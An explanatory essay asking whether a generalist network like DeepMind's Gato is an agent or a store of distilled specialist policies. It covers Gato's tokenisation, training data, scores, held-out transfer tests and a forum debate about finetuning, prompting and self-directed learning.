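# Whether a generalist model is an agent: finetuning, prompting and systems that adapt themselves

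## The question and the terms it needs

A generalist model is a single neural network that performs many unrelated tasks, such as playing video games, captioning photographs and steering a robot arm. Researchers disagree about whether such a network is an agent, meaning something that acts to achieve goals, or a store of separate skills with a convenient way to call them up. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's Gato, one network trained to imitate hundreds of specialists, as an agent. A machine-learning practitioner replied in *gato as the dawn of early agi*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Gato was no more an agent than a cloud drive full of good models, because a person still had to retrain it for anything new. Even a weak general intelligence, the practitioner wrote, "would know how to finetune itself, or do the equivalent".

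The disagreement is easier to see by comparing two systems that play the same 600 video games through the same controller and get the same scores. The first is a folder of 600 programs, one for each game, that take in the screen image and send back button presses. A menu script recognises which game is running and launches the matching program. The second is a single neural network. What, if anything, does the network have that the folder lacks?

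By stipulation, the network plays no more games than the folder of 600 programs and plays them no better, and someone watching the screen could not tell which of the two was sending the button presses. The network may even have been trained on recordings of all 600 programs. If there is a difference, it probably shows when somebody plugs in a 601st game. The menu has no entry for that game, so the script stops or launches the program for the most similar one. The network will send some button presses, because it accepts any picture as input. We would have to test it to find out whether those presses are any good and what it would take to improve them.

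### A controller, a network and some recordings

Each program in the folder is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Suppose each policy is a neural network, whose weights (the numbers inside it) determine how it responds. A policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)$, the probability of an action $a$ (press jump), given an observation $o$ (the current screen) and a context $c$ (whatever else the network has in view, such as the last few seconds of play). Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The folder contains 600 different settings of $\theta$, while the single network uses one setting for every game. Reed and colleagues stress this distinction because many earlier systems reused one network design across tasks but had separate weights for each.

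Under this definition, a library with a selector, meaning a fixed set of policies plus a rule that chooses which one to run, is also a policy, because it takes in screens and puts out button presses. Pointing out that the network is a policy therefore doesn't settle the puzzle.

Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning a network plays by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Somebody has to wire each game up so that software can read off the score or the result, which is why, as *Pixels to Play* (2025) observes, the approach typically stays within a single game. Behaviour cloning avoids the wiring. It starts from recordings of an expert, each a series of screens $o_t$ paired with the buttons $a_t$ that the expert pressed, and adjusts $\theta$ to make

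$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, c_t)$$

as small as possible, which amounts to making the expert's presses as probable as possible. Recordings are easier to come by than rewards. *Cortex* (2026) describes how the makers of NitroGen, a recent game-playing network, assembled 40,000 hours of them from internet videos in which players display their controller on screen: a separate model finds the controller in the picture and reads off the buttons.

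Cloning has a known weakness called compounding error. A small slip takes the game to a screen that no expert reached, where the network has nothing to imitate, so its next slip is larger. Cloning also rewards the network only for matching the expert's button presses, since the formula above has no term for winning. A network trained this way can learn to win, but winning doesn't by itself show that anything in it is aimed at winning.

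When the expert is itself a neural network, researchers usually use the term distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of one or more others. Distillation turns the folder of networks into the single network.

Suppose somebody now wants the model to play game 601. The conventional approach is finetuning, which means collecting recordings of the new game and continuing to train the model on them, changing its weights. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, typically matches full finetuning while updating less than 1% of a model's parameters. Someone still has to gather the recordings, choose the settings and start the run. The process is self-finetuning if the system being trained makes at least some of the decisions about what to train on, how to train or when.

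The other remedy is prompting, which changes $c$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed. A prompt is text, a demonstration or other input placed before the task. For example, the owner of the network might show it a short recording of game 601 before letting it play. In-context learning is improvement that comes from examples or experience in the context, with the weights fixed. The context window is the amount of input the network can have in context at once, and in game-playing networks it can be very short. According to *Cortex*, NitroGen trained with one frame of context, while another network, P2P, has a history of 200 frames. At 30 frames a second, 200 frames cover less than seven seconds, which is too short for a demonstration of a whole level.

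Researchers can test whether training on 600 games helps with a new one by keeping the new game out of training, as a held-out task, and measuring transfer, the effect of the earlier training on the new task. Transfer is negative when the earlier training makes the new task harder to learn. *NitroGen* (2026) reports such a test. The team trained a network on everything except one game, finetuned it on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same data with the same compute budget. Averaged over different amounts of data, the pretrained network completed 10% more tasks in relative terms in a top-down dungeon game and 25% more in a 3D role-playing game. (A 10% relative gain would raise a success rate of 50% to 55%.) With only 30 hours of data, the advantage reached 52% on some types of task. These gains are evidence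 that something carries over between games. The test did not measure self-finetuning, because people picked the held-out game, supplied its data and ran the training.

### General, agent, autonomous

Within a few lines, the practitioner in *gato as the dawn of early agi* claims that Gato is not much of an agent, describes what a real general intelligence would be able to do, and remarks that Gato is not "an autonomous thing". These are three different criticisms, and one could apply to a system without the others.

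How general a system is depends on how many tasks it can do and how new they can be. Its agency depends on whether its behaviour is directed at outcomes, though how definitions of agency apply to a fixed set of policies is a separate dispute. Its autonomy, in the sense relevant to the argument about finetuning, depends on who decides what it learns next.

A network that captions screenshots from any game, including games released after its training, would be general. But it doesn't press buttons, pursue a result in any game, or influence its own training.

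AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is close to the reverse. It chooses every move to win, and it can only play Go. Its training included games against itself, so in one sense it generated its own training data, but people chose the game and the goal, and it could not have switched to another game, such as chess, on its own.

The model that reads controller displays in videos would have autonomy alone if it were given a routine that finds the frames on which it is least certain, requests labels for them and retrains on those labels. This is called active learning. The system would choose what to train on next, but it would still do only one narrow task and would not play any game.

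Agency in real systems is mostly a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of several properties. Three of its grades for three well-known systems show how little the properties vary together. ChatGPT-3.5 here means the chatbot without tools, and Waymo is a self-driving car.

| System | Generality | Goal complexity | Autonomy |
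|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Waymo | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Goal complexity is only a rough stand-in for agency, since a system can be wholly directed at a simple goal. The autonomy column needs more care, because most of the literature uses "autonomy" to mean something other than control over learning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean the capacity to act without external direction. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) mean the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their examples, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower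 autonomy. Under either definition, a car can drive autonomously all day while engineers decide everything about its next round of training, so Waymo's 4 for autonomy doesn't show who directs its learning.

People have reasons for conflating these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, rely on capability benchmarks, and that under one influential scheme for grading progress towards general intelligence, autonomy is expected to rise with generality. It may well do so, but Feng and colleagues reply, in effect, that it need not, since a developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action.

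*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) addresses the narrower sense, autonomy over learning. It proposes an architecture in which one system learns by observation, another learns by acting, and a third produces internal signals to switch between them. For game 601, an AI built this way would decide for itself whether to watch more recordings or practise playing, whereas people made that decision for NitroGen.

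### Where the change sits

Suppose somebody connects a generalist model to a 601st game and play improves by the end of the evening. Something must have changed, and the change could be in any of four places.

When a system adapts, it may change only its choice among stored policies. The menu launched the program for one racing game, scored poorly, and switched to another program, but the policies themselves stayed the same. Many robots adapt in roughly this way. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model selects skills and a separate controller executes them. Selection can achieve more than the word "menu" suggests, because a new sequence of old skills may accomplish a task that no single skill covers.

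The change may be in the context window, which now contains the evening's failures, so the same weights respond differently to the same screen. Some networks also carry a recurrent state, a running internal summary of what has happened. It behaves much like a context window in that clearing it returns the network to where it started.

Notes kept outside the model are another possibility. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes agents with a written memory for facts and preferences ("the user prefers simple wording") and a library of procedures, such as the steps for writing an abstract. A language model writes both from records of what people did. For game 601, the notes might include which door is a trap. Notes have no effect until the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its actions, copies them into the context. Jiang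 and colleagues class most such stores as tools, so in their view adding notes to them does not change the agent itself, but someone who counts the notes as part of the system would say that it has learned.

Finally, the weights may have changed. Huang and colleagues give a practical way to tell these cases apart, which is to remove the demonstration, clear the recurrent state, block access to stored episodes, or restore the old weights, and see which of these brings the old play back. They also warn against treating weight changes as permanent and other changes as temporary. A file of notes can last through any number of sessions, and some methods change a small set of "fast" weights during a task and discard the change afterwards.

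Measured results give only limited support to the view that changing a model's weights is real learning and other ways of adapting are substitutes. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-parameter language model a series of related tasks in each of four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory, and scored every task before the model could adapt to it. The model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts without adaptation, 49.4% when its earlier attempts were replayed in the context under the best of four rules for what to keep, and 51.6% when weight updates by reinforcement learning were added. The last gain is small, and the comparison covers only one model and 109 tasks, but the weight updates did seem to add something that replay did not. With replay alone, the model looked fewer things up and often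 skipped checking the current task, and the updates helped restore those checks. Experience in the context is available immediately but takes up limited space, whereas weights take up no context space but need a lot of computation to update, and an update that helps one task can hurt another.

In that experiment the weights changed after each round of attempts, with no person approving the updates. The model trained on its own attempts but directed almost nothing, because a loop that the researchers had written set the tasks, selected which attempts to keep and applied the updates on schedule. For game 601, a person might collect recordings and start the finetuning, a script might finetune the network every night on whatever it played that day, or the network's own output might pick the levels to practise and launch the run. All three change the weights, but only the last is self-finetuning.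 Similarly, a user can write a prompt, a script can assemble one, or a model can compose its own. The cases in this dispute, from Gato to models that write their own weight updates, therefore need comparing by both where the adaptation happens and who directs it.

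## Gato, one network trained to imitate hundreds of specialists

Gato is a single neural network with 1.18 billion weights that plays Atari games, captions photographs, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind announced it in May 2022. Like a large language model, it was trained to continue sequences, but its sequences contain images, sensor readings and actions as well as text. It learned to act by behaviour cloning, which means imitating examples of behaviour, and most of those examples came from other AI systems.

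### Everything becomes a token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into short pieces called tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the network receives a sentence as a sequence of whole numbers. Reed and colleagues extended this scheme to everything Gato observes or does.

Text takes the numbers from 0 to 31,999. Continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint or the torque a motor should apply, take the next 1,024. The software divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and uses the number of the bin. A torque of 0.5 lies three-quarters of the way along that range, in bin 768, so it becomes token 32,768. Actions always lie between −1 and 1 in these environments, but sensor readings can be much larger, so the software first compresses them with

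$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \cdot 256 + 1)}$$

A reading of 256 becomes 1 and a reading of 1 becomes about 0.45, so almost half of the positive bins are for readings below 1. Button presses are already whole numbers, so they don't need this conversion.

The software cuts each picture into square patches 16 pixels wide and orders them row by row, like words on a page. A small image network turns each patch directly into a list of 2,048 values, without first giving it a number in the vocabulary, and adds a code for the patch's position in the picture. The main network receives every other token as a list of the same length.

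For each timestep, the sequence contains the observation (text first, then image patches, then other readings), a separator, and the action. Gato's main network is a transformer, the design most language models use, with 24 layers and a window of 1,024 tokens. It predicts each token from the earlier ones in its window, weighting them through a learned mechanism called attention.

Training minimises

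$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

where $b$ runs over the training sequences in a batch, $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$, and $L$ is the sequence length. The mask $m(b,l)$ is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 if it is anything else. On text this is ordinary language modelling. On actions it is the behaviour-cloning formula from the previous section, with the tokens so far as the observation and context.

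The mask means training never rewards Gato for predicting the next screen. It may learn something about the consequences of its actions, but only as far as that helps it copy the expert. Masking observations may not be the best choice. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) describes JAT, an open model inspired by Gato, and reports that predicting observations as a second objective helped it learn to act.

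### The experts and their recordings

Reinforcement learning produced most of the control data. For each Atari game, the team trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded roughly 20,000 episodes, or complete runs of the task, during training. An agent that is still learning often plays badly, so Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert return, meaning the best average reward that the agent sustained. Gato was therefore trained mostly on competent play.

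Calling these experts "hundreds of specialists" is a slight exaggeration. DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D levels, accounts for 254 of Gato's control tasks, but a single agent made all the recordings for it, and the team had trained that agent on only 18 of the levels. For BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the expert was a scripted bot that had information Gato would not get.

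DeepMind's count of 604 tasks consists of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text, captioned images and questions about images. Each dataset counts as one task, however many different things a person might ask a model trained on it to do. Some of the control tasks are also much more alike than others. Of the DeepMind Lab levels, 237 are hand-built and use almost the same map. They differ mainly in details such as wall colour and lighting, although the designers meant them to test a range of skills, such as climbing stairs and using particular tools.

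### Telling the network which task it is in

Gato receives no task label. Its observations often identify the task, since an Atari screen looks nothing like a robot's camera view. But some tasks can look much the same at the start, such as reaching for a point, pushing an object and picking one up in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

Reed and colleagues addressed this with prompts. They began 25% of training sequences with a segment from another episode, recorded from the same expert on the same task. Half of these segments came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is visible and can indicate the goal. The other half came from random points. At test time, the prompt is a successful demonstration.

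Without a prompt, a cloned policy can start the wrong task and continue with it. The experts in the recordings were always doing the right task, so their first few moves are good evidence of which task it is, and cloning trains the network to use that evidence. But when Gato is acting, the first few moves in its window are its own. If it wrongly starts pushing, it then treats the push as evidence that the task is pushing. Researchers call this self-delusion. A demonstration at the front of the window reduces it by providing evidence that does not depend on Gato's own actions.

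In Gato's control loop, software converts the prompt and the first observation into tokens, and Gato outputs the first token of an action. That token joins the sequence, and Gato outputs the next, until the action is complete. A specification supplied with each environment sets the number of tokens per action, such as one for an Atari button press and several for a robot arm movement. The software then carries out the action, and the environment returns a new observation, which goes at the end of the sequence. Google DeepMind (2022) describes the prompt as fixed and optional, and Gato's weights also stay fixed throughout the loop.

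### Scores on familiar tasks

Reed and colleagues score each control task on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is expert performance. Gato scores above 50% on more than 450 tasks. They report this as a share of all 604 tasks, although eight of those are datasets with no expert return to compare with. The evidence for Gato's language ability is much thinner. It consists of sample captions and some hand-picked conversations in which Gato's replies are often shallow or wrong.

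Averages over 50 runs of each task show how uneven the control results are:

| Domain | Mean score (% of expert) |
|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid world with instructions) | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (3D levels) | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 87.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 68.0 |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies), from sensor readings | 63.6 |
| Procgen (arcade-style games with generated levels) | 60.8 |
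| Atari (51 standard games) | 30.9 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | 26.3 |

Gato's mean of 91.4% in DeepMind Lab suggests that it passed the 50% threshold on most of the 254 levels there. If so, those levels probably make up around half of the 450. Gato's breadth is real, but much of the headline number comes from a set of closely related levels.

On Atari, Gato reached or beat the average human score in 23 games. A network of the same size, trained only on the 51 Atari games, did so in 44. In the other seven, the experts whose recorded play it learned from had also scored below the average human, so it reached human level wherever its recordings contained superhuman play. Reed and colleagues, who had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, take the gap as a sign that a bigger Gato would do better. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show whether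 Gato had too few weights or too little practice on Atari, since it divided its training among many domains. In either case, the other domains did not help Gato play Atari, and combining them all in one network seems to have reduced the number of games it played at human level by about 20, a loss that a separate program for each game would have avoided.

A network with 79 million weights, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, learned all 50 Meta-World tasks from 50 single-task experts and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. "A Generalist Agent" describes this as distillation. Evidently one network can imitate dozens of specialists with very little loss in performance when the tasks are similar enough.

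None of these scores measures transfer, because Gato had trained on all of these tasks. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat strong play within a game and transfer to another as separate achievements. They add that sharing a pretrained network across settings does not by itself demonstrate transfer.

### Why the team finetuned instead of prompting

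Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to attempt a new task after seeing a demonstration of it, but they concluded that a useful demonstration would not fit in the model's context window.

The arithmetic is easy to do for Atari. The appendix on position codes works through an image of 80 by 64 pixels, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 patches. With one token for the separator and one for the button press, a timestep costs 22 tokens, and

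$$\left\lfloor \frac{1024}{22} \right\rfloor = 46$$

so 46 frames fit, prompt included. *Gato’s Generalisation*, a critical essay from 2022, arrives at a similar estimate of perhaps 50. The appendix does not say that its example is an Atari screen, however, and the true figure may be lower. Gallouédec and colleagues say that JAT's window covers 19 times as many Atari timesteps as Gato's, thanks to a scheme that spends two tokens on each. If they are comparing windows of equal length, a Gato timestep costs 38 tokens and only about 27 fit. (A 6 × 6 grid of patches, plus separator and action, would give exactly 38.) Atari agents commonly act on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, and at that rate 46 frames last about three seconds.

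Other environments leave even less room. Some images take more than a hundred tokens each, so fewer than ten timesteps fit in the window. The real robot arm needs a new command every 0.05 seconds, and to keep up, the team cut the context to a length of 1 when testing on it, which left no room for a demonstration. Lengthening the window would have required much more computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the window's length.

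A short window need not hurt performance on familiar tasks. *NitroGen* found no benefit in giving its game-playing network more than one past frame, probably because the first frame in those games already shows what to do. A short window is a much bigger obstacle when the network has to learn something from what the window contains.

Reed and colleagues tried prompting Gato with demonstrations in new environments, but in early tests it did not do significantly better with them than without. They blame the short context window, and they may be right, but Gato's training could also explain the result. Every prompt in training came from a task that Gato was also learning through its weights, so the network could do well in training by using prompts only to identify the task. The tests don't show which explanation is right, or whether a longer window would have been enough.

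So the team finetuned Gato. They chose each new task, trained an expert to produce demonstrations of it, and trained Gato on those demonstrations for 10,000 more steps.

### Four tasks kept out of training

Reed and colleagues withheld all data for four tasks from four domains, then finetuned and compared networks with different pretraining. One was pretrained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the new task's domain, and one only on text and images, with no control data. A fourth started from random weights. Because each comparison required training new networks, the team used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million weights.

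The team then finetuned each network on between one and 1,000 expert episodes. They drew these from the best 2,000, in nested sets, and repeated the draw three times. During finetuning they ran the network in the environment every 100 steps, smoothed the scores, and reported the highest, which somewhat inflates the results for all four networks.

In cartpole swing-up, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, the network must swing a pole upright by moving the cart it hangs from. It receives sensor readings rather than images. Pretraining on all the data gave the best results, followed by pretraining on the Control Suite alone. Pretraining on text and images alone was no better than starting from random weights. Data from other control domains therefore helped on this task beyond what closely related tasks provided, which is the kind of transfer expected of a generalist model.

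On the Meta-World task, an assembly job for the simulated arm, pretraining on all the data again worked best, followed by pretraining on Meta-World data alone. The gap between the two was smaller here, but it held for every number of demonstrations. Pretraining on only text and images gave worse results than starting from random weights.

In the DeepMind Lab task, a player must collect green apples first and then a gold one. Pretraining on other DeepMind Lab levels brought the reward close to the maximum of 19, leaving no visible room for data from other domains to help. This time, pretraining on text and images alone did better than starting from random weights. Reed and colleagues suggest that the rendered scenes look natural enough for skills from captioning photographs to carry over. If so, the network transferred visual skills, and the result is little evidence about whether skill at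 acting transfers.

On the Atari game Boxing, by contrast, the network that started with random weights appeared to do better than every pretrained version, including the one trained on all the other Atari games. The team hypothesizes that Boxing looks too different from anything in the pretraining data. They also cite earlier findings that Atari games differ so much in visuals, controls and strategy that transfer between them is hard.

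*Gato's Generalisation* attributes the pattern across the four tasks mostly to how close the pretraining was to the new task, and critics went on to argue that Gato is little more than its experts combined. Four tasks are very few for a conclusion in either direction, and a single game can't show how well game-playing networks transfer in general. The pretrained network in *NitroGen* did gain on held-out games, so the Boxing result doesn't hold for all games. That network had trained on more than 1,000 games, all with the same layout of buttons and joysticks, so its training was much more likely to include something similar to a new game, and it never had to learn new controls.

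### Stacking blocks with a real arm

The robot experiments give the most impressive numbers in favour of transfer. They use a benchmark in which an arm must stack a red object on a blue one with a green object in the way. The objects have awkward shapes and come in groups of three. Five of these groups never appeared in Gato's training.

Without any finetuning, Gato handled the unfamiliar shapes about as well as a published network that had learned only this task by behaviour cloning. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on the first group and 66.5% on the fifth, compared with 23% and 66% for the other network. Gato did generalise to new shapes, but this isn't evidence that training on Atari or captioning helped, because a network trained on neither did about as well.

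The team then finetuned Gato on demonstrations with the unfamiliar shapes, recorded from a more capable stacking agent. After 10 episodes, Gato matched that agent in simulation and on the real arm. Its performance was best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, when it surpassed the agent, and dropped slightly with 5,000. In simulation, larger versions of Gato needed fewer episodes than smaller ones, and the 79-million-weight version was clearly the worst.

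A network could hardly learn to stack from scratch with ten episodes, but Gato had already trained on stacking other shapes with the same kind of arm. An appendix tests how much the rest of the training mattered, again with the 364-million-weight version and in simulation. The network pretrained only on the robot's own domain performed best overall. After one finetuning episode it matched a strong baseline trained on 35,000 episodes, and with more it did better than the baseline. Even a network pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite beat the one pretrained on the full mixture when given either no finetuning data or a lot of it. Gato's fast adaptation to new shapes therefore seems to come from its earlier stacking practice, and the hundreds of other tasks appear to have hindered it. DeepMind's later work on robot arms, *RoboCat* (2023), kept most of Gato's training procedure.

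The last test changed the goal from stacking red on blue, as in all of Gato's robot data, to stacking blue on green, again with unfamiliar shapes. A person used a 3D mouse to guide the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The team finetuned Gato on these, and mixing in some simulated demonstrations of the same task improved the result. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real arm. A network trained from random weights on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

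A gap of that size is strong evidence that pretraining helped. The second network reliably moved towards the blue object, and occasionally picked it up and set it on the green one, but almost never produced a stable stack. This suggests that 500 demonstrations taught it which object to go for, but not the fine control that Gato already had from stacking red on blue. The team did not report this test for a network pretrained on stacking alone, so the gap is not evidence that games, text or photographs helped.

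### How the tasks separate inside the network

Reed and colleagues also examined Gato's internal activity during different tasks. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks and ran a 128-token stretch of each episode through the network. For each stretch, they averaged the network's internal values halfway through its 24 layers, then plotted the averages in two dimensions using methods designed to keep similar points together.

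Episodes of the same task form clear clusters, and tasks from the same domain usually lie near each other. Cartpole swing-up, which Gato was not trained on, appears next to another Control Suite task. Much of the image-and-text data overlaps with pure text, while tasks that involve actions form their own clusters.

The network's internal values thus contain enough information to tell the tasks apart, and they place a new task near similar ones. Part of this may reflect the input, since frames from one game resemble each other before any network has processed them, and the plot covers only one layer. The clusters would fit either a program that picks a stored policy or a network that reuses the same skills across tasks, since both would need to identify the task.

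## The argument that Gato is a store of models with a way to pick one

The practitioner who compared Gato to a cloud drive was answering a forum post from 2022 that called Gato a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The post relied on the robot experiments, in which Gato caught up with its expert after ten episodes of finetuning. The practitioner asked whether Gato did anything except compress a large number of learned policies into one network, and answered that it didn't. The argument runs:

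1. Gato distils existing policies. Other systems had already learned the tasks, and Gato copies them.
2. It shows little transfer beyond that. Training on one kind of task does little for the others.
3. Prompting Gato is like picking a file from a drive.
4. A new task still needs a person to finetune the network, just as it would with a file from the drive.
5. So Gato is no more an agent than a drive full of those policies, with a small script for choosing which one to load.

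The practitioner added that any genuine AGI, however weak, "would know how to finetune itself, or do the equivalent". The comparison with the drive doesn't depend on this claim about general intelligence.

### Whether the experts are still there to use

Most of Gato's control data came from trained policies, so the claim that Gato distils existing policies is largely right. The practitioner also concluded from this that anyone who can train a Gato must already have the expert policies, and that Gato therefore just adds a step to what they could already do.

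Another commenter objected that people often have the recordings without the expert. The expert may be a human, or a search procedure too slow to run during play. The owner of a policy may refuse to share it, or may have deleted it. Or the expert may depend on information that exists only in a simulator, such as the exact position of every object. Such an expert won't work on a real robot, but a network trained on its recordings with only camera images as input may.

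Some of this applies to Gato. People wrote its text and captions, and the scripted bot that solved the BabyAI grid worlds had information that Gato lacked. For four simulated robot-arm tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded the behavior of an agent that had learned from human demonstrations. The practitioner replied that "RL policies" was shorthand for all the sources of data, and that the control results were the ones everyone was talking about.

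The objection changes little for DeepMind, which trained most of the control experts and presumably still had them. The drive would need at most 343 files to cover the 596 control tasks, because one agent made the recordings for all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks. The objection has more force against other projects. NitroGen learned from internet videos of people playing, so its experts were people rather than models that could be saved on a drive.

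The same commenter pointed out that a network trained by imitation can outperform the players it imitates. Suppose an expert presses the right button nine times in ten, with its mistakes scattered at random, and a game takes ten right presses in a row. The expert wins with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A network that learns those frequencies and always makes the most probable press wins every time, though it would gain nothing if it pressed buttons with the same frequencies as the expert. Training only on selected recordings can also help. A player that acts at random and wins one game in a thousand is not worth imitating as a whole, but somebody could train a good policy on its wins.

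Gato's results are weak evidence of this effect. On average, it scored lower than its experts in every control domain it trained on. It beat the expert in the stacking experiment after finetuning on unfamiliar shapes, but the practitioner argued that this "expert" was really a baseline, because it had trained only on the other shapes. Earlier work on the same benchmark had used the same kind of finetuning, and the practitioner thought the results were broadly similar.

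### How much carries over between tasks

The practitioner described Gato's transfer results as mostly or entirely negative, and compared adding text to its training with uploading a poor language model to the drive, where it "just sits there". Both statements are too strong. Pretraining on everything worked best for the cartpole and simulated assembly tasks, and pretraining on text and images alone helped on the DeepMind Lab task. But broad pretraining seemed to hurt on Boxing and in the simulated stacking tests, so "little transfer" is a fair summary.

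Oliver Sourbut, who wrote *Gato's Generalisation* as a devil's advocate, suggested that some of the remaining gains might come from what he called burn-in. A network with random weights spends its first training steps reaching a region where it can learn efficiently, and almost any earlier training would save it those steps. But pretraining on text and images should also provide burn-in, yet it gave no advantage on the cartpole task and hurt performance on the assembly task. The benefit on those two tasks therefore probably came from the control data.

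Some of that control data was closer to the held-out tasks than the phrase "other domains" suggests. Gato was trained on dozens of variants of simulated walking and hopping bodies, which run in MuJoCo, the physics simulator also used for the cartpole and assembly tasks. The published comparisons don't separate the effect of these bodies from that of Atari or captioned photographs. If the bodies were responsible, the best evidence for broad transfer in Gato shows only that similar tasks help each other.

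One commenter replied that the comparison with the drive fails once significant transfer appears. A drive with a selection rule is worse than Gato to the extent that Gato can handle a new task with few or no examples. The commenter accepted that Gato had not shown much of this ability, and would have been surprised to see much of it in such a small network trained on so few tasks. The commenter expected it to appear in larger networks trained for longer on more tasks.

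The practitioner agreed that this might happen, but said that people can get transfer without training a model like Gato. They can finetune a single specialist, pretrain on a group of similar tasks and then finetune, or pretrain on everything, as DeepMind did. All three approaches benefit from transfer, and the most closely related tasks transfer most. The computation used to train on captions could therefore have been used to train on more robot data. The practitioner guessed that the best mixture lies somewhere between one task and all of them.

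The simulated stacking results fit that guess well. The cartpole result fits it only loosely, because the full mixture beat pretraining on the Control Suite alone. A mixture of physics simulations without the photographs might have done even better, though. Four held-out tasks are too few to show which mixture is usually best, and the answer may well change as networks grow.

### Finetuning the nearest specialist instead

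The practitioner also proposed a rival method for new tasks, which is to find the existing policy that seems closest to the task and use the whole computing budget to finetune it. This saves the compute needed to train Gato, and each step of finetuning also takes less compute because the specialist policies are generally much smaller than Gato.

Suppose both methods end up equally good at the new task. Let $G$ be the cost of training Gato, $g$ the cost of finetuning it for one new task, and $s$ the cost of finetuning the nearest specialist. For $n$ new tasks, Gato is cheaper when

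$$G + ng < ns, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{G}{s-g} \quad \text{if } s > g.$$

If $s$ is no larger than $g$, Gato never recovers the cost of its training. If finetuning a specialist costs twice as much as finetuning Gato, and training Gato costs as much as 1,000 of its finetuning runs, then Gato becomes cheaper after 1,000 new tasks. The practitioner had in mind someone with one task, for whom the rival method looks attractive, but a laboratory that expects many new tasks might reasonably choose differently. Reed and colleagues make a similar case for robotics. Each change of hardware means collecting new data and retraining, so they want one agent that can adapt to a new body from little data.

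The practitioner said the rival method would work for robot stacking, with caveats, because earlier researchers had done roughly that, but didn't know whether it would work for other tasks. DeepMind's four held-out tests don't settle this, since they compare networks of one design with different pretraining, and none of those networks is an existing expert that the team finetuned. The proposal was a reasonable baseline to run, and its success outside stacking was a prediction.

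Sourbut also wanted to compare Gato with its experts on the number of weights and the computation needed for each action. He expected Gato to do worse on most tasks. His reference point was DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games by trial and error, with a separate network of little more than a million weights for each game. At that size, 51 networks, one for each of Gato's standard Atari games, would together have less than a tenth as many weights as Gato. Gato also uses its weights for much besides Atari, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it undercuts the idea that one big network must be a compact way to store many skills.

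### Whether the network sorts tasks into separate compartments

In an article for a general audience, a writer for The Next Web similarly compared Gato to "a video game console that can store 600 different games" rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The writer called it a bundle of narrow, pre-trained models.

Gato is not literally a store of models. It contains none of its experts' weights, and it runs every task through the same network. The drive analogy is harder to refute because it concerns what a user can do with Gato. The practitioner argued that someone with the drive could do just as much, regardless of how the two work internally.

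Sourbut nevertheless suspected that training had produced something like a console inside the network. His hypothesis has three steps. Gato first learns useful internal descriptions of each kind of input, such as images or joint angles. It then uses these descriptions, and the pattern in which inputs arrive, to recognise the domain and the task, and marks them with an internal tag. Later layers use the tag to send each task along a mostly separate route, where the network has more or less memorised what to do. Sourbut called this last step the most speculative. He expected any generalisation to come from the shared descriptions of the input, and did not believe that Gato contained a general core for strategy or planning.

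He proposed several experiments to look for the tags:

- Train a very simple classifier to name the task from the network's internal values at each layer, and see how early it succeeds and whether there is a depth at which it suddenly improves.
- Discard most of the detail in those values, for instance by keeping only whether each is positive or negative, and see whether the classifier still works.
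- Search for directions in the internal values that become highly active for one domain or task and not for others. (A commenter on the essay thought researchers should be able to locate such paths, given how well the tasks separate.)

DeepMind's plot of task clusters covers a small part of this, but neither the plot nor a successful classifier would show that the network uses task information to choose between separate routes.

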